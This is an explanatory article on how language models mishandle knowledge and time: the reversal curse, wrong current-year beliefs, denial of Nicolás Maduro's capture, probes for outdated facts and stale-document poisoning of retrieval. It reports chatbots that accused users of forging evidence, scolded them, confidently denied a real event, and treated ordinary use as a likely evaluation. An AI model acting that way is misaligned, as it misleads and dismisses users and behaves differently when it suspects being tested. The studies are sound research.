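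They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 55% | about 28% |
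| Write an example that meets extra conditions | 40% | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting | 40% | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because the researchers doubled that error rate. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so after doubling, 100% means no better than guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. The post halves all three rates to undo it, but the researchers had doubled only the first, so the post's figure of 20% for the other two tasks is too low.

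Its other main objection is more serious. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that no human would combine these right and wrong answers, but they did not give people the same tasks. Students do memorize definitions they can't apply. Some tasks were also hard for reasons that had little to do with the concept. In psychology, for example, a model had to write a passage that showed two biases and avoided a third. The rhyme example is hard to explain this way, but the researchers selected that example.

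A separate test needs no human comparison. The researchers asked each model to write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model whether the text fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before they answer, did so about 2% of the time. These are the raw rates, which are half of those in the paper. Reasoning may let a model check its work against the definition.

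The reasoning models did much worse on another automated test, in which each model wrote questions, answered them and graded its own answers. About a third of the time, o3-mini's grade didn't match the kind of answer it had been told to write. The researchers describe this rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding. But arithmetic slips and overly strict grades would also raise the rate, even if the model understood the concept.

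Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "Potemkin", which implies a façade with nothing behind it, because GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the error. This knowledge just did not control what it wrote. There was a similar split when Claude added 36 and 59, but in that case the answer was right and the explanation was wrong. Whether such a model understands rhyme is part of a wider dispute.

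### The reversal curse

A single fact can be split in the same way. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They used 30 paraphrases of each fact, always with the two parts in the same order, and then asked about it from both ends:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
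|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% right | 0.0% right |
| Description, then name | 96.7% right | 0.1% right |

When the name had come before the description in training, giving the model the description did not make the right name any more likely than a random one. Larger models did no better, and including other facts in both orders didn't help.

This is less surprising given how models learn. A sentence that starts with Barrington's name trains the model to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title, so the weights may link the two in only one direction.

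GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten tries at each question. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. Berglund and colleagues are cautious about this result because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training text, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. But Llama models without that kind of training had the same trouble.

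The curse applies to facts in a model's weights, not to facts in its context. If the sentence about Barrington is in the conversation, GPT-4 can easily name the director of "A Journey Through Time". A chatbot with a search tool can therefore avoid the problem if it finds a page that mentions both the director and the title.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare. Famous facts usually appear in both orders, so today's chatbots are most likely to fail on obscure ones. The studies of newer training methods used smaller models, so they don't show how often the leading chatbots of late 2026 still fail.

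Changing how a model trains helps more:

- Golovneva and colleagues also trained models on text with the word order reversed and names kept intact, which greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.
- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learnt by filling in gaps in text. Llama scored 0%.
- *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the failures to word order and not to a misunderstanding of how relations reverse. Training on both orders largely removed them.

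*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every sentence should be reversed. "Tom Cruise is an actor" doesn't make "Tom Cruise" the right answer to "Who is an actor?" A model that learnt to swap the two halves of every sentence would make new mistakes.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when training removes the reversal curse. With ordinary training, Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, scored close to 0% on reversed facts. The researchers then preceded each fact with a copy that had some words hidden, so that the model sometimes had to work out the first name from the rest. Accuracy rose to 45% on invented celebrities and 17% on nonsense words, but stayed at 0% when the first name was never hidden.

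Inside the model, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that the training had added a second entry for the reverse direction instead of joining the two into one. They looked only for simple, linear connections, so they may have missed a more complicated one. If large models also store the two directions separately, correcting one may leave the other out of date. A chatbot might then name a company's new chief executive correctly but, when asked about the previous one, say that person still runs the company.

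## Gemini 3 and the year 2025

A model can also store conflicting versions of today's date in two places. Training text can't supply the correct date, because people use a model only after its training data end. Several chatbots have got the year wrong, and some have kept arguing for the wrong year no matter what evidence the user showed them.

### Articles from the future

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, the researcher whose name had once led Claude to invent a paper, tried it a day early, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). The review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account. When he told the model that it was 2025, it kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. He gave it articles, images and Wikipedia entries from 2025, and it accused him of faking them all with generative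 AI. It pointed to "dead giveaways" of forgery in genuine Wikipedia entries and to tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails.

Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he switched it on, the model searched the web and conceded that he was right. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model apologised.

The story rests on one person's account of one conversation, and Karpathy thought Google might have given him an earlier version with "a stale system prompt". If that prompt contained an old date, the model was following its operator over a user, which is usually what developers want. If the prompt contained no date, the model had to rely on its weights, and Digital Watch reports that the model's pretraining data ran only through 2024.

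Gemini 3 also doubted the date when its prompt was up to date. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked it to edit her work and read the summary of its reasoning that Google displays. According to the same review, the system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. The model's reasoning placed this date in the future, treated the newsletter as a "purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", and did not accept that GPT-5 was a real model. Its editing suggestions were ordinary and gave no hint of this reasoning. Another user found that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of coding sessions and sometimes doubted web search results too, so web search, which worked for Karpathy, isn't a reliable fix.

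Gemini 2.5 had the same problem. In April 2025 a user posted some of its reasoning on Google's developer forum, in a thread called *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025). The model had attributed 2025 timestamps in a script's output to a faulty clock on the user's machine. When the user told it that the date was 3 April 2025, its reasoning treated the date as wrong and listed a typo, a sincere mistake, a test and a wrong clock on the user's side as possible explanations. It replied that its "internal system clock" showed 3 April 2024. The model has no such clock, and the day and month probably came from the conversation and the year from its weights.

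This kind of error can waste users' time. Another person in the thread describes asking for help with a Windows network problem. The model kept attributing the problem to an incorrect system date, so the user went looking for a fault that did not exist.

### Bing and the unreleased film

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot made the mistake even though it had the right date. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that when a user asked where the latest *Avatar* film was showing, Bing replied that it was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. When the user asked for today's date, Bing correctly gave 12 February 2023. It still maintained that the film was unreleased, saying, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022" (Fortune, 2023).

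When the user objected, Bing resolved the contradiction by changing the year, which had been correct, instead of its false claim about the film. It said it was "very confident" that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone was malfunctioning, and scolded the user for arguing. The correct date probably came from its context and the claim about the film from its weights, although nobody outside Microsoft could check.

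The evidence consists of a user's screenshots. Business Today's *Microsoft's new Bing powered by ChatGPT hates admitting its mistakes* (2023) could not rule out that they were fake, but it mentions another user who asked the same question and also ended up arguing with Bing about the date. The first user soon posted another screenshot in which Bing apologised.

### Two current years

The Stanford study by van Adrichem and colleagues shows how a model can state one year while its language implies another. It measures both:

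- The **stated year**, which the study calls the declarative current year, is the model's average answer to ten requests such as "As of today, what is the year?"
- The **implied year**, or associative current year, is the year at which the verbs that the model predicts after "In [year] there" switch from the past tense to the present or future.

Models learn the implied year in pretraining. Across 13 pretrained models, the implied year differed from the year the training data ended by an average of 0.85 years. The text-prediction method in *Dated Data* was off by an average of 2.7 years on the same models.

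The implied year seems to come from simple regularities in the training text. Pretraining for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, has two stages that use different collections of documents. The researchers sampled both collections and counted how often each tense followed the phrase "In [year] there". The counts alone implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second, and the implied year of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 2022 to 2024. The researchers also found a single direction in the model's activations that affected the tense. When they replaced its value with the one from a prompt about a different year, the predicted verb usually changed to the tense that suited that year.

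But the model had learnt only which verb tenses go with which years, not where events fall on a timeline. When the researchers replaced the year with an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", OLMo 2 still preferred the past tense, even though those games took place more than two years after its data ended.

The year a chatbot states comes from post-training. After pretraining alone, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. After training on example dialogues, it answered 2023 every time. The researchers then repeated this training with altered dialogues. When they removed every example that contained a year, the model answered 2021 every time, so learning to follow instructions was enough to make its answers consistent. When they instead added 200 to every year, it answered 2223, which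 showed that the years in the dialogues determined which answer it gave.

### Trying to move both at once

The researchers then tried to change both the stated year and the implied year in the small OLMo 2 model. They first tried the usual remedy, a line in the system prompt that gives the current year. They had trained this version of the model with such a line, and they tested it on every year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of the 351 trials, but the implied year matched in 1.7%.

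The second figure makes prompting look worse than it would be in ordinary use. The implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so it could match at most 12 of the 351 targets, and it matched about six. The dates that matter in practice are those close to the model's cutoff, and for these the prompt worked about half the time by the study's strict standard of an exact match.

The table shows what happened with three of the target years. Each cell gives the stated year first and the implied year second.

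| Method | Target 2005 | Target 2029 | Target 2223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 2005 / 2020 | 2029 / 2029 | 2223 / 2023 |
| Retraining on dialogues with shifted years | 2005 / 2020 | 2030 / 2029 | 2223 / 2022 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 2005 / 2023 | 2029 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 |
| Weight edit aimed at the implied year | 2023 / 1999 | 2023 / 2029 | 2022 / 2223 |

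Retraining moved the stated year to within a year of the target in all eight cases, but the implied year matched the target exactly in only one. For targets in the past, the implied year stayed at 2020. A likely reason is that the example dialogues contain far less text than the pretraining data, where almost every dated sentence reinforced the old link between year and tense.

Weight editing is more precise. The researchers calculated a small change to the weights that overwrote one association, either the answer to "The current year is" or the links between years and tenses. Each edit came close to its target and barely affected the other year.

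The two edits failed to carry over because the two years depend on different parts of the model. When the researchers switched off small groups of layers, one word at a time, the verb tense depended most on the layers that processed the year. The stated year depended on different places for different wordings of the question, so there was no single place to edit. The researchers tested the two edits separately, and making both in the same model might still work.

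Larger models did somewhat better, but not consistently. With a year in the prompt, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 always stated the right year. Its implied year matched in 53% of trials, the best result in the study. Google's Gemma 3, at the same size, stated the right year only 30% of the time.

Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test Gemini 3, or whether a model with an outdated implied year is more likely to argue with its users. Their results more directly explain a milder error, such as a model writing "the upcoming Q2 launch" two months after the launch, an example from tianpan.co's *The Five Definitions of 'Now' Inside Your LLM Prompt* (2026). A model could do that even after stating today's date correctly, if its wording follows the implied year.

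### What year should a model expect?

A model without a calendar can still estimate the date, much as someone back from a long expedition can. Today's date is

training cutoff + delay before release + time since release.

A model may have learned roughly when its training data ended, and it can learn from writing about earlier models how long after that a model is usually released and how long it then stays in use. tianpan.co's *Knowledge Cutoff Is a Silent Production Bug* (2026) puts the delay before release at 6 to 18 months and says that companies then typically use a model for another one to two years. A developer who worked on Google's software tools for Gemini put the delay at 6 to 12 months in a talk that Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era* summarizes.

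Suppose the data end in December 2024, as they roughly did for Gemini 3. Suppose also that any delay from 6 to 18 months is equally likely, and that the conversation is equally likely to fall at any point in 18 months of use. The earliest possible date is then the end of June 2025 and the latest is the end of 2027. The average is 12 months of delay plus 9 months of use, which gives the end of September 2026. The probabilities for each year are:

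| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0% | 8% | 58% | 33% |

An ideal reasoner with these assumptions would have guessed 2026, which was wrong on the day Karpathy tried the model. But it would have had no reason to argue with him, because it would have considered 2025 possible and ruled out 2024.

The answer depends on the assumptions, and delays vary a great deal. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) lists a delay of about five months for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but 16 months for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With a delay of five months and a single year of use, the probability of 2025 rises to 58% and that of 2026 falls to 42%. Some models also stay in use much longer than that. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* listed Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, alongside Fable 5, which came out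 in June 2026. Under any of these assumptions, 2024 is not a sensible guess, because it could be right only if someone were running the model before release, within days of the end of its data.

A good answer to "What year is it?" would therefore be something like "probably 2026, but I can't tell from here". Some models say only that they can't tell. In June 2025, tanaikech asked Gemini for the date through Google's developer interface (*Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, 2025). Gemini replied that it had no clock and could only report its cutoff or admit that it did not know. That reply was honest and much better than inventing a system clock, but Gemini could also have estimated the date.

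### Why the default guess runs early

In the Stanford experiments, the year a model stated followed the dates in the example dialogues. Developers collect those dialogues before release, so a model that copies their year doesn't account for the time between collection and release, or for the time it is in use afterward. Pretraining doesn't correct this, because all of its data dates from before the cutoff.

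A model may also place its own cutoff too early, since its data cover the last few months so thinly. Of the 13 pretrained models in the Stanford study, eight had an implied year earlier than the year their data ended, and only one had a later year. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs by testing models on dated events, found a likely cutoff of October 2023 for Llama 3.1, while the Stanford study lists December. *LLMLagBench* also notes that models may give a cutoff that is too early when asked, yet invent details of events long after their real cutoff.

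The facts a model recalls suggest an even earlier date than grammar does. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked two pretrained OLMo 2 models for the latest example of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. Only 4% of the answers were correct as of the cutoff, while 81% were real but older examples. A model that estimated the year from the latest events it could readily recall would be off by several years, even before allowing for the delay.

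### When more evidence doesn't help

An early guess at the date is understandable, but it doesn't explain why Gemini 3 rejected article after article. It may have treated deception by users as likely. Suppose a model gives 2025 a probability of 1% and 2024 the other 99%, and a user shows it a news article dated 2025. The article is unsurprising if the year is 2025, but if it is 2024, someone must have forged it.

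Suppose the model estimates that one conversation in a thousand contains such forgeries. The two explanations then have weights of 0.01 and 0.99 × 0.001, so the probability that it is 2025 rises to 91%. If the estimate is half of all conversations, the second weight becomes 0.99 × 0.5, and the probability rises only to 2%. Ten more articles would add little, because someone who forged one could forge the rest. A web search is better evidence because a user can't easily fake the whole web, although a model may still assign some probability to an elaborate test in which the tester has faked the search results too.

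These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody outside Google knows whether Gemini's computations resemble them. Blair did find signs of such suspicion. Gemini 3 often told her it was more than 99% likely to be in a simulated environment. During a casual coding task, it put the chance that someone was evaluating it at between 10% and 65%. She speculates that Google used so many tests in training that the model learnt to treat almost anything as a test. Google would have had little incentive to remove this habit, since it might also have raised the model's test scores. Checking this conjecture would require Google's training records.

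Training chatbots to reject false premises may also contribute. Developers want a chatbot to correct a user who asks why the Earth is flat. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as by stating that crabs are fictional, the model "may revert to its training data". A model whose data end in 2024 could treat a true statement about 2025 as another false premise. This is also conjecture, but it would explain why the model treated Blair's newsletter as fiction without objecting.

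Some doubt about a user's date is reasonable, because people invent dates for stories and experiments. A model doesn't have to resolve that doubt before helping. Gemini 3 treated the date as hypothetical when it edited the newsletter, and the result was apparently fine. The same assumption could cause more trouble in a task such as fact-checking, where a model that treats a text as fiction has no reason to flag its false claims.

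### A date in the system prompt

The usual fix is to state the date in the system prompt, as Anthropic does in its Claude apps. This takes little effort and often works. When tanaikech put the current time into the system instruction, Gemini gave the correct date. The fix can still fail in several ways.

The simplest explanation is that nobody gives the model the date. Users in the Gemini 2.5 thread reported that the Gemini website gave the right date while the same model in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, was a year behind. One of them pointed out that AI Studio provides no tools by default, so the model can't look up the date. A user reported a similar contrast in 2026, in the forum thread *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*. The Gemini model in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, offered to add references to the user's website, but every link it supplied was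 dead. Its explanation was that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. The Gemini website gave the same user several current links.

A date in the system prompt can also go stale if a developer types it in once instead of having the software update it, and Karpathy may have had a prompt like that. A model may ignore even a correct date. The website tianpan.co describes agents that give their cutoff year when asked for the date, even though the system prompt has the right one. It recommends adding a rule that the system prompt overrides the training data when they suggest different years, and reports that this measurably reduces the error. But the rule would make a model stick to a stale date just as firmly.

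Outdated facts are a separate problem from a wrong date. A model may state correctly that it is 2026 and still describe the world as it was at its training cutoff, because the date alone contains no information about later events.

### Models in 2026

In May 2026, for the blog post *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, sphelps asked chatbots what they could infer from the conversation alone about the world after their training. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Gemini Pro model all took the date, 9 May 2026, from the text their operators had supplied, and none insisted on an earlier year.

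Unlike Gemini 3, Claude distinguished between the date in its prompt and the real date. It had high confidence that the prompt gave this date and somewhat less that the date was real, since it could be in "a test harness with a frozen date". It considered whether the date was real the point most in need of checking, but still accepted the date as a working assumption and reasoned from it. This is a sensible way to handle the doubt, because nothing is lost if the date is right.

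However, the test was fairly easy. It was a single conversation with each chatbot, and the question encouraged caution by asking what the model would check. Claude's prompt also stated that its knowledge ended in January 2026, only a little over three months earlier. The gap was probably larger for Gemini, but only its final answer is public, and Blair's final answers from Gemini 3 had shown no sign of disbelief either.

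There seems to be no published test of how GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 respond to a date they did not expect. Shorter gaps between cutoff and release should make the error less common, even if the models reason no better. The four Claude models that Anthropic listed in October 2026 have a cutoff of June 2026, so one that simply guesses its cutoff year will be right until the end of December, and the first weeks of January will be a harder test.

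## Chatbots that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro

A chatbot can't work out what has happened since its training ended just from knowing today's date. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Hours later, a little before 9 a.m. US Eastern time, the magazine Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Two replied that this had not happened.

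Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes much of Wired's report. Wired's journalists used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, since most people use those, along with Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Wired had asked for comment, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini got the news right.

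ChatGPT wrote "That didn't happen" and said that Maduro was still in power. It attributed the user's belief to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and "confusing sanctions, charges, or rhetoric with actual military action". Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the premise and that Maduro was president "as of late 2025". It suggested that any claims to the contrary came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. But the capture had happened. Neither chatbot knew what the user had read, and both gave explanations that would fit almost any false rumour.

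The test covers one question on one morning, so it can't show how often such denials occur. ChatGPT's answers also changed quickly. Marcus got a correct answer a couple of hours later, and so did the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University on 5 January. But Republic World (2026) still found ChatGPT's answer ambiguous in a test published that day.

### Three faults in one answer

Three things had to go wrong for ChatGPT to give that reply:

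- **An old cutoff.** The training data of the version that Wired used ended in September 2024, about 15 months before the raid.
- **No search.** The news was already on the websites of major newspapers and agencies, but ChatGPT answered without it.
- **Absence treated as evidence.** ChatGPT had no record of the capture and concluded that there had been no capture.

A search would have helped, but a newer cutoff would not, because no developer can train a model on events from the same morning. Without a search, the chatbot could still have avoided the third fault by replying that it had no record of the capture but that the capture might have happened since its training.

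That third fault is a reasonable habit applied in the wrong place. If someone asks why the United States captured the president of Mexico in 2015, a model can safely deny that it happened, because such an event would have been widely covered in the training text. But a model has no record of an event after its cutoff whether or not it happened, so the missing record is not evidence either way. The model has only its prior estimate of how likely the event was and the fact that someone is asking about it.

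Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to Maduro's capture during those 15 months, and people are 1,000 times as likely to ask why he was captured if he really was. When a user asks, the odds that he was captured are then 1 to 999 multiplied by 1,000, or about even. These figures are invented, but with any similar ones it makes sense for the model to check before answering.

### The decision to search

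Wired described the denials as expected behaviour for models with old training data. The Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), published in the Columbia Journalism Review, disagrees. It argues that if the training cutoff were the real limit, ChatGPT would have kept giving outdated answers. On 5 January, ChatGPT answered the same question correctly by finding news from after its cutoff. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT probably searched the web on 5 January but not two days earlier.

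Searching the web costs money and makes the user wait, so most products don't do it for every question. Software uses the question's wording and context to determine whether a search is needed. Companies don't publish how this works, and it can classify a question wrongly. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question about Maduro's capture as "likely fraud", which according to CJR led it to use less computing power on the answer.

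Marcus suspects that OpenAI had patched the problem by the time he tried it, and says that AI companies use large numbers of people to make such corrections. He may be right, but the same software may also have run a search the second time without any correction, and by then there was more coverage to find. A user could not tell which explanation was true.

CJR calls the failure a product defect, because OpenAI promises in its marketing that ChatGPT will decide when to search. This seems fair for a question about the capture of a head of state, but other questions less clearly call for a search. *LLMLagBench* reports that Llama 3.1 70B, when asked whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required intervention, cited older US standards and did not mention a stricter EU limit from February 2024. Nothing in such a question refers to recent events, so a chatbot with a search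 tool might not use it.

Products still differ in whether the chatbot or the user decides to search the web. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) compared the makers' help pages in September. ChatGPT searches on its own when a question seems to call for it, while Google doesn't explain when Gemini searches. Claude's users turn search on for each conversation. Perplexity is built around search, so its denial in January is the more surprising of the two.

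### A team with three coaches

Most facts that go out of date attract less attention than the capture of a president. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) examined 1,342 of these facts, such as who coaches a team, governs a state, chairs an organization or owns a company. They took the dates from Wikidata, a public database, and asked six small open models 3,511 questions about particular years.

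They say a fact has drifted if the right answer changed between a model's cutoff and April 2026, the date of their data. Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C since then. The table shows how they would classify answers to "Who coaches the team in 2026?"

| Model's answer | Cutoff in 2024 (no drift) | Cutoff in 2022 (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Anachronism | Stale recall |
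| B | Anachronism | Obsolete-current |
| C | Stable-correct | Correct, though the change came after the cutoff |
| D, who never coached the team | Wrong, but not analysed separately | Confabulation |

The model with the 2022 cutoff could not have learnt about C, so B is the most recent answer it could have learnt from its training text. If it names A, its answer was already out of date when its training data ended.

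The second kind of error, stale recall, was slightly more common, with 454 cases across the six models compared with 396 obsolete-current answers. These errors resemble those of the OLMo 2 models that gave real but old examples when asked for the latest Olympic host. Confabulations far outnumbered both kinds of stale answer combined, at 2,139. Some of those may be correct names that the matching software failed to recognize, but small models asked about an obscure team seem to invent a coach more often than they recall a former one.

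A model has to keep A, B and C apart to answer questions about the past, and the year in the question helps it choose among them. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" (Real Madrid) and the same prompt for 2020 (Juventus). In four models with about 8 billion parameters, the year changed how the model represented Ronaldo and also acted directly on the last position before the answer. When the researchers copied the model's representation of Ronaldo from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt, Real Madrid became more likely and Juventus less likely, while the probabilities of his other clubs barely changed.

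The study covered only questions that the models answered correctly. When a question is about a year after the training cutoff, a model has no stored answer that fits, but it usually still gives an answer.

### A signal about events the model never saw

Elbadry and colleagues tested whether drifted facts can be distinguished from unchanged ones. They first tried existing methods for catching errors, most of which measure how unsure a model is or how consistent its answers are. These methods had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56, close to chance. The researchers then trained a probe on each model's activations at the start of its answer. The probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93 on facts left out of their training.

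The year in a question could have revealed the answer, because drifted facts mostly involve recent years. The experiment therefore used only questions about years after each model's cutoff. Without this restriction, the probes scored 0.94 to 0.98.

The gap between the two approaches makes the probe look slightly better than it is. Confidence checks look for wrong answers, not changed facts, and based on the paper's counts, these small models were probably right about only about 15% of the unchanged facts. A perfect error detector would have flagged the other 85% along with the changed ones, for an AUROC of about 0.58. The low scores therefore don't mean that confidence is useless for catching errors in general. A direct comparison of answers gives better evidence that stale answers can be confident. In cases of stale recall, 31% of answers showed less uncertainty than the typical correct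 answer.

It may seem odd that a model's activations could contain information about events after its training. The most obvious explanation is that some posts change hands often. A model could learn that football coaches rarely last, and the probe could detect this without the model having any idea about a particular coach. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with a formula that uses only the history of the post:

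chance of change = 1 − exp(−rate × years since the cutoff)

If a team changed its coach five times in the ten years before the cutoff, the rate is 0.5 a year, and the chance that it has changed coach again within two years after the cutoff is 63%. For a company that changed its chair once in those ten years, the chance of another change is 18%. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, this formula had an AUROC of 0.709, well above any of the confidence checks, and the probe scored 0.905. For posts that had never changed holder, the formula gives every question the same score, but the probe reached 0.777.

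Turnover therefore explains some but not all of the signal. The formula ignores how long the current coach has been there, as well as elections, term limits, retirements announced in advance and runs of defeats, all of which a model could have read about before its cutoff. A better formula might explain more of the signal. The probe did best on facts that often appear near dates in a large collection of web text (0.945 for the top quarter and 0.782 for the bottom quarter), which fits the idea that it depends on such hints.

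Another test used facts that changed between two models' cutoffs, so they had drifted only for the older model. When both models were given the same questions, the older model's probe gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. Each model had its own probe, but the probe for Llama 2, the oldest model, gave unusually low scores to facts that had not changed. This is evidence against the explanation that the older models' probes simply give higher scores in general.

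None of this shows that the models use the signal when they answer. The researchers removed a different direction from the activations than the one the probe reads, and this changed few answers. A chatbot that could act on the signal might say "it was B when my training ended, but coaches change often".

### Checking one answer in five

The probe is useful if someone can check only some of a model's answers. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that looks up the 20% of questions with the highest scores and keeps the model's own answer for the rest.

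| How the system chooses what to check | Outdated facts caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Probe for wrong answers | 29% |
| Uncertainty about the first token | 45% |
| Turnover formula | 49% |
| Probe for drifted facts | 63% |

If 100 of 1,000 facts were out of date, 200 checks would catch 63 of them using the best probe and 49 using the turnover formula. Only a closed model's developer can run the probe on it, but anyone with a list of past office holders can use the formula. Uncertainty does surprisingly well here, although it was close to chance in the main comparison. In a second version of the experiment, which counted errors differently, no method based on confidence caught more than 34%.

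The simulation assumes that every lookup returns the right answer. It also covers only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs no later than June 2024, so it is unknown whether the signal is as clear in the models behind current chatbots.

### More than one cutoff

The turnover formula and the decision to search both depend on knowing when a model's knowledge ends, which a single date describes poorly. *LLMLagBench* estimates when it ends by asking the model 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. Another model grades each answer from 0 to 2, and a program looks for dates at which the scores drop.

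| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Dates at which scores drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |

All three models gave cutoff dates for themselves that were too early. The developer's date for GPT-OSS-120B is also misleading, because the model's scores fell ten months before that date. A company that relied on it might let the model answer questions about early 2024 without a search. Users would seldom get a warning, because the model declined only 32% of the questions about events after the drop, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% after its second drop.

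Claude's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. The benchmark's creators suggest that the first drop marks the end of an early stage of training. I doubt this, because in their results a dozen models from nine developers drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have stopped collecting data at the same time. The questions may become harder at that point, or the web text that all the developers use may have changed.

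A cutoff can also be early because web archives gathered in one year include many pages from earlier years, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. A model trained on a recent archive may therefore be trained on many copies of an old version of a page and only one of the current version. *Dated Data*, the 2024 study that estimated cutoffs mainly from how well models predicted successive monthly versions of Wikipedia pages, traced much of the mismatch to these two problems.

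The older fact has usually had more time to be written about. If B coached a team for five years and C replaced B three months before the cutoff, B had 20 times as long to appear in match reports. Nobody seems to have counted how many documents state old facts and how many state their replacements, so the size of this advantage is unknown. It would help explain why the models in the coaching example so often gave names that were already out of date at their cutoff.

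Many developers don't provide even one cutoff date. In *How Stale Is Your AI?*, Jozefiak found official cutoffs for only 10 of 20 current models in September 2026.

### Outdated documents

A search can also return a page that is out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official advice or rules were reversed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One is the advice to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumps normally. Another is the Chevron doctrine, under which US courts deferred to government agencies until the Supreme Court ended it in 2024.

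The researchers first asked each model the question without any document. If the model gave the current answer, they asked again with a short statement of the old advice, labelled with its year, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The table shows the medical results for four open models. The researchers had told these models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned in training.

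| Model | Recent reversals answered correctly with no document | Correct answers lost after seeing the old advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70% | 85% |

Newer models did better on recent medical reversals, but GPT-4o was right about only 76% of them and Claude Opus 4.5 about 87%. All twelve models in the study did better on a separate set of older reversals, and most scored 100%, although those questions may also have been easier.

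The second column overstates the danger of an ordinary search, because these models were following an instruction. Without that instruction, and with a plainer label on the document, the old advice overturned 30% of the smaller Llama model's correct medical answers and 37% of the smaller Qwen model's. These rates are still high, and they are more relevant to a doctor who types in a question and lets the chatbot search. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers. That is close to the rates in the table, so it may also partly reflect instruction-following.

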